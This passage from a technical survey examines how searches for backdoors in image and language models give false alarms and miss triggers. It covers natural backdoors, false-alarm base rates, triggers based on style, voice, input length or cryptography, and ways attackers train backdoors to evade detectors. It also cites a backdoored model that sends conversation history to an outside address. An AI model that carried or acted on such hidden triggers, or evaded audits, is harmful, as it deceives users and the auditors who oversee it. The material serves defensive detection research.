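A developer has to decide whether a model needs repair before repairing it, and a search can give the wrong answer. Some detectors raised no false alarms in testing, but they were tested on so few clean models that false alarms could still far outnumber real detections.

### Three kinds of error

A search for hidden behavior can mislead an auditor in three ways:

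- It flags a clean model as backdoored.
- It turns up an ordinary weakness, and the auditor reports it as a planted backdoor. This can happen in a backdoored model too, in which case the verdict is right but the evidence is wrong.
- It creates the behavior, by pushing the activations to values that no real input would produce. The model would never behave that way in use.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives an example of misleading evidence from a model whose backdoor was triggered by a user's obsession with Harry Potter. The method scored 512 texts that the model had generated, and the only one related to the backdoor came second, 7.4 standard deviations above the average. The top text was the number "13427", and the third was a line of arithmetic. An auditor who reported only the top text would have been right to suspect the model but would have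 misidentified its trigger.

### Natural backdoors

Clean image networks, meaning ones that nobody has tampered with, have universal perturbations, but these are usually faint patterns with no chosen target class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) asked whether clean models also have weaknesses that look like planted triggers. The paper defines a natural backdoor as a fixed transformation that makes a clean model assign most inputs to a chosen class, without changing what a person would see in them.

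One study searched 56 models from the internet for triggers of the same form as 20 kinds of planted backdoor. A trigger for an image model counted only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart. The search found 315 natural backdoors, meaning ones that nobody had planted, with at least one in every model. In a VGG-16 network, adding a patch that covered 0.9% of the image made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the predicted label for 90% of the test reviews.

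Finding a trigger that is small for its effect, as Neural Cleanse tries to do, therefore doesn't prove tampering. A warping trigger that fools a classifier almost every time is stronger evidence of tampering than an equally effective patch. Across 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best natural patches worked on 88% of images on average, but the best natural warping triggers worked on only 32%.

Natural backdoors seem to come largely from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with different architectures trained on the same data. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time.

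Existing scanners found fewer natural backdoors in the 56 models. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65. They missed many exploitable weaknesses, but in a search for sabotage, a more thorough scanner would raise more false alarms.

*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to filter out natural triggers by checking whether a trigger resembles the features that distinguish the two classes involved. This check can keep a false alarm or discard a real trigger. In one clean model, two classes of sign looked so similar that small, arbitrary changes were enough to make the model mistake one for the other. The trigger resembled no distinguishing feature, so the method wrongly kept it. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes happened to differ in having red or white borders, so the method wrongly discarded the trigger as natural.

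### Natural vulnerabilities in the TrojAI models

Reese and colleagues took each TrojAI team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half the teams had misclassified. In nine of the first 12 rounds, 4% to 14% of the clean models met this condition, including 36 of 252 in round 5. The other three rounds had only one or two such models each.

These models are only candidates, because a wrong verdict doesn't prove that a model has an exploitable weakness. To see what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 same-sized random groups of clean models. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, which was unusually high among the candidates. In round 5, half the candidates had been trained on a collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets.

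Neither pattern held in every round. Round 4 had only six candidates, and at a 95% threshold about one in 20 settings will stand out by chance. The results are a reason to compare a suspect model with clean models trained similarly, but they don't establish what causes false alarms.

To look for actual weaknesses, the researchers attacked the traffic-sign models from round 11. Many of the triggers planted in these models were small colored polygons on the sign. The researchers optimized patches of three sizes to make each model consistently mistake one class of sign for another. They placed the patches on the sign or in a corner of the image and ran each attack from five random starting points.

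Large patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models, probably because a large patch can act as the main sign in the picture. Small patches, covering 5–15% of the sign, were the closest comparison with the planted triggers, and with these only backdoored models had a long tail of high success rates. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong class as that trigger. Many also looked like the planted polygon, so the search had in effect recovered it.

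Once the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, clean and backdoored models responded similarly. None of the remaining small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. The researchers also replaced the optimized patterns with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar sign. Black patches on the sign sometimes worked, but the optimized patterns always worked best, so just covering part of the sign does not explain the effect.

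Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack from natural vulnerabilities, and that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the program's scores. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin. Only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was wrongly flagged by half the teams, so there were hardly any shared false alarms that natural patches could explain. Nor does an 80% success rate separate planted triggers from natural vulnerabilities in general, since Tao and colleagues reached 93.82% on a clean ImageNet network. The round 11 models had been trained, to varying degrees, to resist adversarial attacks, which may have made natural patches weaker.

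A natural vulnerability can be a real object instead of a patch. If a model learns from satellite images that soccer fields usually belong to schools, someone could disguise a military base by building a soccer field there. Reese and colleagues measured this kind of dependence in a satellite image classifier by comparing error rates between groups of images from the same class. For military facilities, the error rate between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. That score is exaggerated because they tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result. They also left for later work whether models with high scores cause more false alarms, which is the most important question here.

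### How a perturbation can create behavior

Unlike patches and words, a perturbation of the activations doesn't go through the model's normal input, and a strong enough one can produce almost any output.

Take a clean chat model and two prompts of the same length. Prompt A asks for the capital of Peru, and prompt B asks the model to write "I hate you". Write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the activations at some layer, over all token positions, and $G$ for the layers above it. If the searcher chooses $\delta = h_B - h_A$, then

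$$G(h_A + \delta) = G(h_B).$$

The model now answers the question about Peru with the first token it would have written for prompt B. The same method works for any first token that some prompt can produce. An auditor who saw only the question and the answer might suspect a backdoor, but the perturbation has only given the model a different request.

This $\delta$ is tailored to one pair of prompts. A universal perturbation can't match every prompt so exactly, but it can drown them out. Most language models rescale the activations before each layer uses them, so their direction matters more than their length. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the original activations and ten times as long, the cosine similarity between the sum and $\delta$ is

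$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.995.$$

The later layers then receive nearly the same direction regardless of the prompt. When $\delta$ is only as long as the original activations, the similarity is 0.71, and the prompt still has a large influence.

The argument is strongest when the optimizer had a target sentence and few limits, because success then mainly shows that the optimizer works.

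### Controls for an optimized perturbation

The control that takes the least compute is a set of random vectors with the same length as the optimized one. If they also make the model write insecure code, any disturbance of that size may be enough, and the optimized direction is little evidence of a trigger. Outperforming random vectors is also weak evidence, because optimized vectors usually do so in clean models too.

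A better comparison is to run the same search on clean reference models, with the same prompts, size limit and number of attempts. Suppose an auditor has $k$ clean references and the suspect gets the highest score. If the suspect were also clean, and otherwise comparable, the probability of this would be

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A clean model has a 50% chance of looking more suspicious than a single clean reference model, so one comparison is weak evidence unless the gap is very large. With 19 references, the chance that it looks more suspicious than all of them falls to 5%. The references should share the suspect's architecture and training data as far as possible. Such references are also better than unrelated models for testing a suspicious patch or string, because natural backdoors often transfer between models trained on the same data.

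Neither control shows that the behavior can occur in use. The auditor needs a real input that reproduces it. Qin and colleagues tried to find such inputs by comparing steering vectors with directions in a sparse autoencoder. They reconstructed the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. If the auditor finds no such input, they can report that the perturbed model produces the behavior, but not that users will see it.

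Finding a real input that triggers unusual behavior doesn't prove that anybody planted it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tests its candidates as ordinary text, so it can't create behavior by pushing activations. It still came close to flagging a clean version of Llama-2, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," changed the subject of the model's answers to unrelated questions and made them very similar.

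### Checking whether a candidate survives small changes

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a verification stage to separate planted triggers from look-alike strings. The main test used Llama-2 models from TrojAI, in which an ordinary phrase triggers a fixed, unrelated phrase. For example, "It is produced in the liver" triggers "Robert Griffin III 2012 present".

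The search starts the model off with a token or two and lets it continue. It keeps any text that contains at least five tokens in a row to which the model assigned a very high probability. Planted sequences stand out in this way, but so do some harmless ones that the model learned in training. Verification then has two steps:

1. Add a phrase such as "Reply in English" to the candidate. The phrase should barely change the answer to a harmless string, but it may stop a planted trigger from working. Keep the candidates whose output changes a lot.
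2. Change the capitalization or insert a special character, so that "The Ice" becomes "The!Ice". A planted trigger should still produce the same response, while a look-alike should produce varying ones.

The candidate's score is the share of these variations that lead to the most common response. Ten changes tried in five contexts give 50 variations, so a response that appears 40 times gives a score of 0.8. The model gets the score of its highest-scoring candidate, so a single robust look-alike is enough to make a clean model look suspicious.

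With greedy decoding, which always continues with the most probable token, verification reduced the candidates in five backdoored models from 539 to 157. With beam search, the added phrases alone reduced the candidates only from 264 to 235. In the final test, on six clean and six backdoored models, the greedy version separated the two groups perfectly, and every clean model scored below 0.15. The beam-search version reached an AUROC of 0.97 rather than 1 because one clean model had a harmless sequence that survived the changes.

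Bhasin and colleagues also tested verification on strings from Rando and colleagues' competition, where the planted triggers and the entrants' strings all switch off refusals. They altered each string and measured how much the reward changed. The table gives the average change.

| Planted trigger | Added phrase: planted | Added phrase: other strings | Changed characters: planted | Changed characters: other strings |
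|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CalatheaOrnata" | 7% | 136% | 4% | 44% |
| Digits and symbols | 5% | 28% | 2% | 6% |
| "SpyL4bb" | 27% | 78% | 9% | 29% |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | 73% | 141% | 16% | 56% |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | 24% | 54% | 25% | 42% |

The planted trigger was more robust than the average entrant's string on every model under both kinds of change. The AUROC for picking out planted triggers was 0.90 with added phrases and 0.84 with changed characters. But the reward for "ILoveAppleJuice" changed by 73%, more than the average for look-alikes on two other models, so a cutoff chosen on one model may not work on another.

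A bigger problem is that the two tests use opposite rules for added phrases. A large change in output counts as a sign of a planted trigger on the TrojAI models, but as a sign of a look-alike on the competition models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which rule to apply. Both tests use the same rule for changed characters, but an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, and verification would then discard that trigger.

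Bhasin and colleagues suggest adding robustness to the search objective. That might produce better reconstructions, but it would make robustness a weaker check, because the optimizer would favor look-alikes that also survive the changes.

### What share of alarms would be correct?

An alarm is also more likely to be correct when backdoors are more common. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for triggers in text that a model has memorized. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed sentence (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models.

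Zero alarms in 13 models does not mean a false-alarm rate of zero. If the true rate is $f$ and the models are independent, the chance of seeing no alarm is $(1-f)^{13}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206.$$

So the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 21%, but also with a much lower one. A scanner with a true rate of 1% would raise no alarm on 13 clean models 88% of the time.

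Now suppose somebody scans 100,000 public models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor of this kind. The scanner catches about 88 of the 100 backdoored models. At a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it also flags about 20,600 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{88}{88 + 20{,}600} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The table repeats the calculation for lower rates. The second column shows how many clean models the scanner would have to scan without an alarm to bring the 95% upper bound down to each rate.

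| False-alarm rate | Clean models needed | False alarms per 100,000 models | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 13 | about 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 59 | about 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 100 | 47% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave more than half the alarms wrong. Bhasin and colleagues' test included only six clean models, so even if a detector had flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would still be 39%. Matsuoka therefore asks for detectors' false-alarm rates to be reported at realistic base rates, and for any screening of public models to adjust for them.

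An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the model is already under suspicion. With a one-in-two chance of a backdoor before the scan, 81% of alarms are correct even at the 20.6% false-alarm rate.

The figure of zero in 13 also covers only backdoors with a fixed output. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues count a model as backdoored if any of ten candidate strings more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code, but they report no results for clean models on this test. Chance alone could cause false alarms. Suppose a clean model has a 15% chance of writing vulnerable code on each prompt, with or without a candidate string, and does so on 3 of the 20 test prompts without one. A candidate then passes the threshold if the model writes vulnerable code on at least 7 of the 20 prompts. The probability of that is about 2% for a single candidate, but about 20% for at least one of ten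 independent candidates.

Follow-up tests can make an alarm much more reliable. Suppose a verification stage passes 90% of the real backdoors and 5% of the false alarms. About 79 real and 1,030 false alarms from the first row of the table would remain, raising the share that are correct from 0.4% to 7%. This assumes that the verification stage's errors are independent of the scanner's. The TrojAI results give reason to doubt this, since some clean models misled at least half the teams' detectors.

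## Which triggers does the search miss?

The search misses a trigger when no single small change has the same effect as the trigger, when the gradient doesn't lead to such a change, or when nobody notices the payload. Researchers have measured some of these failures on short phrases and image patches, but there is hardly any evidence on how well the search would find triggers such as a speaker's voice or the length of a conversation.

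### Four assumptions

For behavior stored in the weights, coverage depends on four assumptions: one fixed change sets off the payload on most of the sampled inputs, that change fits the search's limits on size or tokens, the gradient leads to it, and somebody recognizes the payload. If each assumption held for 80% of a model's hidden behaviors, independently of the others, the search would cover only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of them. If an image trigger differs for every image, no fixed change matches it. In Mack and Turner's test, the gradient probably led away from the backdoor that swapped addition for multiplication, because other changes had larger effects.

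### A trigger that leaves no gradient

Suppose a payload depends on one hidden unit whose output is $\max(0, s - 10)$, where $s$ is a number the unit computes from earlier activations. On clean inputs, $s$ lies between −1 and 1. The search can raise $s$ by at most 5, while the real trigger raises it by 12. The slope in the last column is the change in output divided by a small increase in $s$.

| Change | $s$ afterwards | Output | Slope |
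|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest allowed perturbation | 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Real trigger | 11 to 13 | 1 to 3 | 1 |

The search misses a trigger when the slope of $s$ is zero everywhere the search can go, even if the trigger works every time. A zero slope doesn't indicate which changes would raise $s$ and which would lower it.

Raising the limit to 20 would allow the right change but wouldn't lead the search to it. A gradient search that starts near zero takes small steps in whatever direction improves the objective. This unit's slope is zero on every input until the perturbation has added more than 9, so the gradient doesn't direct the search toward activating it. If other parts of the model respond, the search follows their gradients instead, and the larger limit gives it more room to find something unrelated.

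Starting from a random vector hardly helps, because its component along any one direction is small relative to its length. If $s$ rises by 1 for every unit along one direction in a layer with 2,048 activation values, a random vector would need a length of about 407 to raise $s$ by 9. A vector that long would probably overwhelm the prompt's effect.

Many language models use smooth units instead, such as $x/(1+e^{-x})$, whose slope is almost never exactly zero. With $x = s - 10$, this unit outputs −0.0011 at $s = 1$ and −0.0027 at $s = 2$. The output falls slightly as $s$ rises, so an optimizer that maximizes the output will lower $s$ and move away from the trigger.

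Real backdoors are often less extreme. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a planted phrase can set off the payload, so a search can make progress by finding part of the phrase. If the trigger is a single token, a search over text also doesn't need a gradient, because it can try every token in the vocabulary.

### How hard the attacker trains the backdoor

An attacker can influence how much gradient a backdoor leaves. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a small text classifier at three training intensities. Moderate training used typical settings and stopped once the trigger worked on 70% of inputs. Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and ran much longer. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate, and also stopped at 70%.

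They then ran three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use gradients to search for a string that pushes many inputs into one class. The third uses statistics of the weights to predict whether a model has a backdoor. On a standard set of TrojAI models, the three had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models.

Two tasks, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the worst case, the weight-based detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. DBS did worse against aggressive training, and PICCOLO against conservative training.

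Yan and colleagues plotted the loss around one planted trigger to find out why. After aggressive training, the gradient had mostly vanished in a wide area around the trigger, as in the hidden unit example. After conservative training, following the gradient still led to the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector would be unlikely to flag it. The second explanation is less convincing, because if the trigger works on 70% of inputs in a two-class task, an average loss of 5.0 means that the loss on the failures averages at least 15, which is very high.

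The experiment covers one small model and two classification tasks, and the plots show a single case. Still, the attacker only had to change ordinary training settings. Detection rates on backdoors trained with default settings therefore probably overstate how often a search would find a backdoor that someone had tried to hide.

### Style, dates and voices

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is an emotional style of writing. Sentences can share a style without sharing any words. A string search might still find one sentence that sets off the payload, but that sentence alone wouldn't show that the style is the trigger. A search over activations has a better chance of finding the style itself if the style shifts activations in a consistent direction.

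In the closest test of this question, Iwahana and colleagues found that BEEAR was much less effective against a Shakespearean style trigger than against a random string. A single shared perturbation therefore seems to approximate a style less well than it approximates a fixed string. Yan and colleagues found that single-word triggers were easier to detect than triggers made of a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

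A date in the prompt is easier to find in principle, because "Current year: 2024." is a fixed phrase. But BEEAR's success against that trigger relied on examples of the attacker's payload. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later attack that puts a date condition into models that use tools. If such a model gets the date from a tool, a search that changes only the user's message can't produce the trigger.

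A search over text will miss a trigger that is a person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech models to misbehave whenever a particular person speaks, whatever they say. One version of the transcription model Whisper replaced the transcript with "I am hacked" on 90.2% of new recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 1.7% of recordings of other speakers. With four other actors as the trigger, the success rate ranged from 50% to 68%.

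A universal perturbation inside the network might work here. In the backdoored Whisper, the direction that separates the target's voice from other voices dominated the late layers of the audio encoder. A differently trained copy of the model had not produced the payload on 16 of the target's recordings. When Krčo and colleagues copied one late layer's activations into it, the payload appeared on 12 of them. But those activations came from recordings of the target, which an auditor who doesn't know the target wouldn't have. They tested voice anonymization and further training on clean data as defenses, but not a trigger search.

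The payload can also be hard to recognize. In another version, the model added or removed a "not" in the target's sentences. This worked on only 35% of suitable recordings, but a reader who hasn't heard the recording could easily mistake the altered transcript for an accurate one.

### Length and position

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses input length as the trigger. One of the paper's models behaves normally on short inputs and gives the attacker's chosen answer on inputs of 90 tokens or more. An ordinary conversation can set off such a backdoor when it grows long enough. In a simulation, the model tried to send the conversation history to an outside address in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 78% of those over 700.

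When the trigger is the length of the input, a search that swaps tokens in a fixed-length string gets no gradient toward it. The search could still set it off by accident, because attaching any string lengthens the input. Wen and colleagues saw this happen with STRIP, a defense that mixes the input with other texts and checks whether the answers stay suspiciously uniform. STRIP added about 60 tokens, which exposed the backdoor when the original input was 65 to 70 tokens long but gave almost no signal when it was 25 to 34.

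They also changed the position numbers the model uses to track word order, without changing the text. Shifting all the numbers by the same amount had no effect. Doubling the distances between them set off the payload on 82% of short inputs, and tripling the distances set it off on all of them. The model therefore responds to the distances between tokens' position numbers, which a search over words doesn't vary.

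A fixed change to the activations might imitate a long input, since a simple classifier could predict input length from the activations at every layer of the backdoored model. Wen and colleagues didn't test this. They tested BAIT, a scanner that looks for suspicious outputs instead of triggers, and it either found nothing or returned an unrelated string. They point out that the backdoor isn't inherently undetectable. An auditor who considers length as a possible trigger can compare the model's answers to short and long versions of the same request.

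### Triggers in several parts

A trigger can also consist of several parts that must all be present. Suppose a payload needs ten particular strings, and the attacker has trained the model to behave normally when any are missing. A prompt with nine of them may then score no better on the search objective than a prompt with none, so a method that swaps one token at a time gets a useful signal only when it completes the last string.

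*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested triggers with one to ten parts. Kaneko used PICCOLO to search for strings that made the model write a known payload, then used those strings to propose likely triggers. Kaneko recorded which ones worked and trained a second model on the results to recognize the trigger condition. For triggers with one or two parts, this took no more examples than training on correctly labeled examples. For three to eight parts, it took about three times as many, and for ten parts, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

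The same problem occurs in a milder form with fixed phrases. In tests by Li and colleagues on text classifiers, one baseline search recovered the single-token trigger "mb" in all ten models. When the trigger was a three-word phrase, the same search recovered only 5 of 30 planted tokens in one set of models and 8 of 30 in another.

The parts can also be in different messages, or in text the user didn't write. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a word, such as "dormant", in the model's earlier answer. A search over single prompts misses this trigger because it stops after the model's first answer. An auditor could search over complete conversations and put candidate words into the model's earlier turns, but this adds many positions to search.

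### Conditions that build up

In Imu and colleagues' attack, a program outside the model counts how many different trigger words the user has written. Based on that count, the program gives the model one of four hidden tokens, each of which produces a different stage of behavior. As the count rises, the model's reasoning is sound at first, then leaves out steps, then contains errors. The final answer stays correct until the last stage.

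A search on the model alone can't reveal the counting, because the weights don't contain it. The search might find the hidden tokens if it covers the whole vocabulary, since each one works as a single-token trigger, but whether it does so in practice is an open question. An auditor who tests the complete application would have to use enough different trigger words in one conversation to reveal the counting. If the auditor checked only final answers, they would miss the two middle stages.

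### Backdoors protected by cryptography

A wider search or a better optimizer might find some of these triggers, but no efficient search can find certain others if standard cryptographic assumptions are true. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results of this kind for classifiers trained by a malicious party.

The first uses digital signatures, which anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer only when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

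This rules out every efficient search over inputs, even one that can read the weights. No universal input perturbation exists, because each input needs its own signature. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check, so someone who examines the weights might notice it. The proof covers only inputs, so it doesn't rule out a perturbation inside the network that switches the result of the check to "valid" and reveals the payload.

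In the second result, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The result applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as Goldwasser and colleagues assume, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one. Newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on similar assumptions.

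In this network the trigger is a universal perturbation, because adding one fixed key to any input flips that input's label. The key is also smaller than naturally occurring adversarial changes. For an input with $d$ values, the key has a length of about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, while those changes have a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the lengths are 10 and 100, ignoring constants.

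So no efficient search can reliably find the small shared change, even though it exists and has an obvious effect. An efficient search that found such changes in backdoored networks but not in clean ones would tell the two apart, which the proof rules out. The proof doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive further training.

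Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. According to Kaneko, they wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights, and they claim that even a defender who has the weights can't set off the backdoor.

### Behavior that nobody planted

All of these constructions need an adversary who holds a secret and controls the weights or the random numbers. They don't show that ordinary training ever produces behavior with the same protection.

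Kaneko proves that an attacker who only poisons the labels of the training data can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from the same kind of labeled data. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 1,000 labeled examples, and the model learns to recognize new triggers. A defender with 1,000 labeled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognizes them too.

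Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number at one secret position, and the hard rule on a secret weighted sum of all 16. With the easy rule, four backdoored language models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, the backdoored models and the defender's models were both right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorized most of their training examples.

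By the same reasoning, a behavior that a model picks up from ordinary data must follow a rule that training can learn, so cryptographic protection is unlikely to be why the search misses it. This extends Kaneko's argument, which covers only poisoned labels. The behavior may still be hard to find, because the proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Anybody who sees a few prompts that start with "Quartz ledger:" can spot the pattern, but guessing the phrase without examples is infeasible. A natural behavior could depend on an equally rare combination of circumstances.

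### Estimating coverage from planted triggers

An auditor can't count the behaviors a search missed in a real model, but can plant triggers in a test model and count how many the search finds. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted phrases, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. That interval applies only to triggers chosen and trained the same way as those 20.

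For a model with several families of hidden behavior,

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_g w_g c_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of the hidden behaviors that belong to family $g$, and $c_g$ is the share of that family the search finds. Planted triggers can provide estimates of $c_g$, but nobody knows $w_g$ for a real model. Suppose the search finds 90% of short phrases and 5% of conditions that depend on the history of a conversation. If only one in five hidden behaviors is a short phrase, coverage is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 22\%$.

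The available evidence covers only a few trigger families. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion gave acceptable detection scores in more than half of TrojAI's rounds, so it fell short in a sizable minority, even though the program planted all the backdoors itself. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviews several earlier search methods and notes that none had been shown to recover the true trigger.

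A related experiment suggests how much a trigger's family can matter. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a known backdoor in a tool-using model that already had another. The triggers were places, ranges of internet addresses, languages and a formal tone. In 115 trials, the new backdoor erased the old one about 56% of the time. It left the old one fully working in 15 trials, all with triggers from different families. When the two triggers belonged to the same family, the old trigger either stopped working or set off the new payload.

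That experiment measured removal rather than search, but it gives reason to expect that results for one trigger family won't carry over to another. Coverage figures are therefore more informative when researchers report them separately for each family and training intensity. Even then, the figures don't cover families that nobody thought to plant.

### Estimating the probability of rare behavior

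Another approach is to estimate the probability of a behavior over a broad range of inputs, including triggers nobody has found. Suppose an auditor estimates that a model produces a payload on one in 100 million random inputs, and the triggers found so far account for 60% of that probability. Missed triggers must then account for the other 40%. This method doesn't require planting any triggers, but it measures the probability of the missed triggers rather than their number.

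*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied whether methods can estimate how often a model produces a rare output. It used language models with one, two and four layers, and output tokens that appear on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to see most of these tokens even once. Wu and Hilton got the true probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times.

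One group of methods uses importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the probability estimate for the search. If a changed input distribution makes such inputs 10 million times as common, each one counts for only a ten-millionth. If 10% of the new inputs produce the output, the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 10^{-7} = 10^{-8}$. One of these methods adapts GCG. The importance sampling methods gave the best estimates overall, but they can fail on the same triggers as any other search.

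The other group of methods doesn't need to find a triggering input. Its best method splits each sampled activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different samples, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare output. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary random sampling.

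Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods of this second kind because estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. For example, SHA-256, a standard function, turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that gives one particular string is infeasible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate at about $2^{-256}$. An auditor might therefore be able to use an estimate to detect a behavior whose trigger no search can find. This can't work against the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, because an efficient estimate that differed between backdoored and clean networks would tell them apart, which the construction prevents.

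It is also hard to estimate how often the hidden unit with output $\max(0, s - 10)$ activates. On ordinary inputs, $s$ never exceeds 1, so recombining two parts of ordinary samples is very unlikely to take it past 10, and the estimate would be zero. Fitting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 would give a probability of about $10^{-243}$. If the trigger is a particular four-token phrase, a random four-token input matches it with a probability of about $10^{-19}$. The recombination and bell-curve estimates are both too low because ordinary activations don't show that this phrase raises $s$ by 12. A better method would have to work that out from the weights.

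An estimate of zero is risky because an auditor may take it to mean that no trigger exists. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches over inputs often return zero for the rarest outputs. Their alternative works on the activations and approaches the rare output in stages. If each of eight stages keeps about a tenth of the samples, the estimate is about $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. This method returned fewer zeros, and it was more accurate than the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The recombination method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more.

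These methods need a precise definition of the payload, so they can't estimate the probability of behavior that nobody has described. The tests used only small models and single-token outputs. For a payload such as insecure code, Wu and Hilton suggest using a second language model to check whether each answer contains a bug. The estimate would then include the second model's mistakes, and if the real behavior is rare enough, those mistakes could make up most of the estimate.

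## How does the search compare with other ways of finding hidden behavior?

Several newer methods find planted backdoors in language models more reliably than a gradient search does. Each relies on a trace the backdoor leaves, such as memorized training text, a payload whose words predict each other, or a difference from a clean model. Each method works poorly when its trace is missing, and most of the best results are for payloads that never vary.

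### Finding the trigger in memorized text

A backdoored model often memorizes the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft uses this to get a list of candidate triggers without computing a gradient:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it writes the user's message itself. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
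2. Remove duplicates, group similar texts, and keep the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts in the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect.
4. Check whether any of the ten best sequences substantially changes the model's behavior.

In the first step, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the generated texts on average, depending on the model and payload.

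The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious. $A$ measures how strongly the model's attention layers draw on the candidate's tokens when processing the prompt. $A$ is close to zero when the payload is a fixed sentence, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

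$H$ is mainly the entropy of the next token, which measures how uncertain the model is. The entropy is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, and 0.17 when one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Extra penalties in $H$ rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. $D$ is a scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

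Averaging over prompts keeps the central idea of a universal perturbation, since one fixed string has to work on all of them. But the candidates come from a fixed list of leaked strings instead of from editing. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, editing strings usually led away from the planted triggers. Ranking a list avoids this problem, because the planted trigger only has to score better than the other leaked strings.

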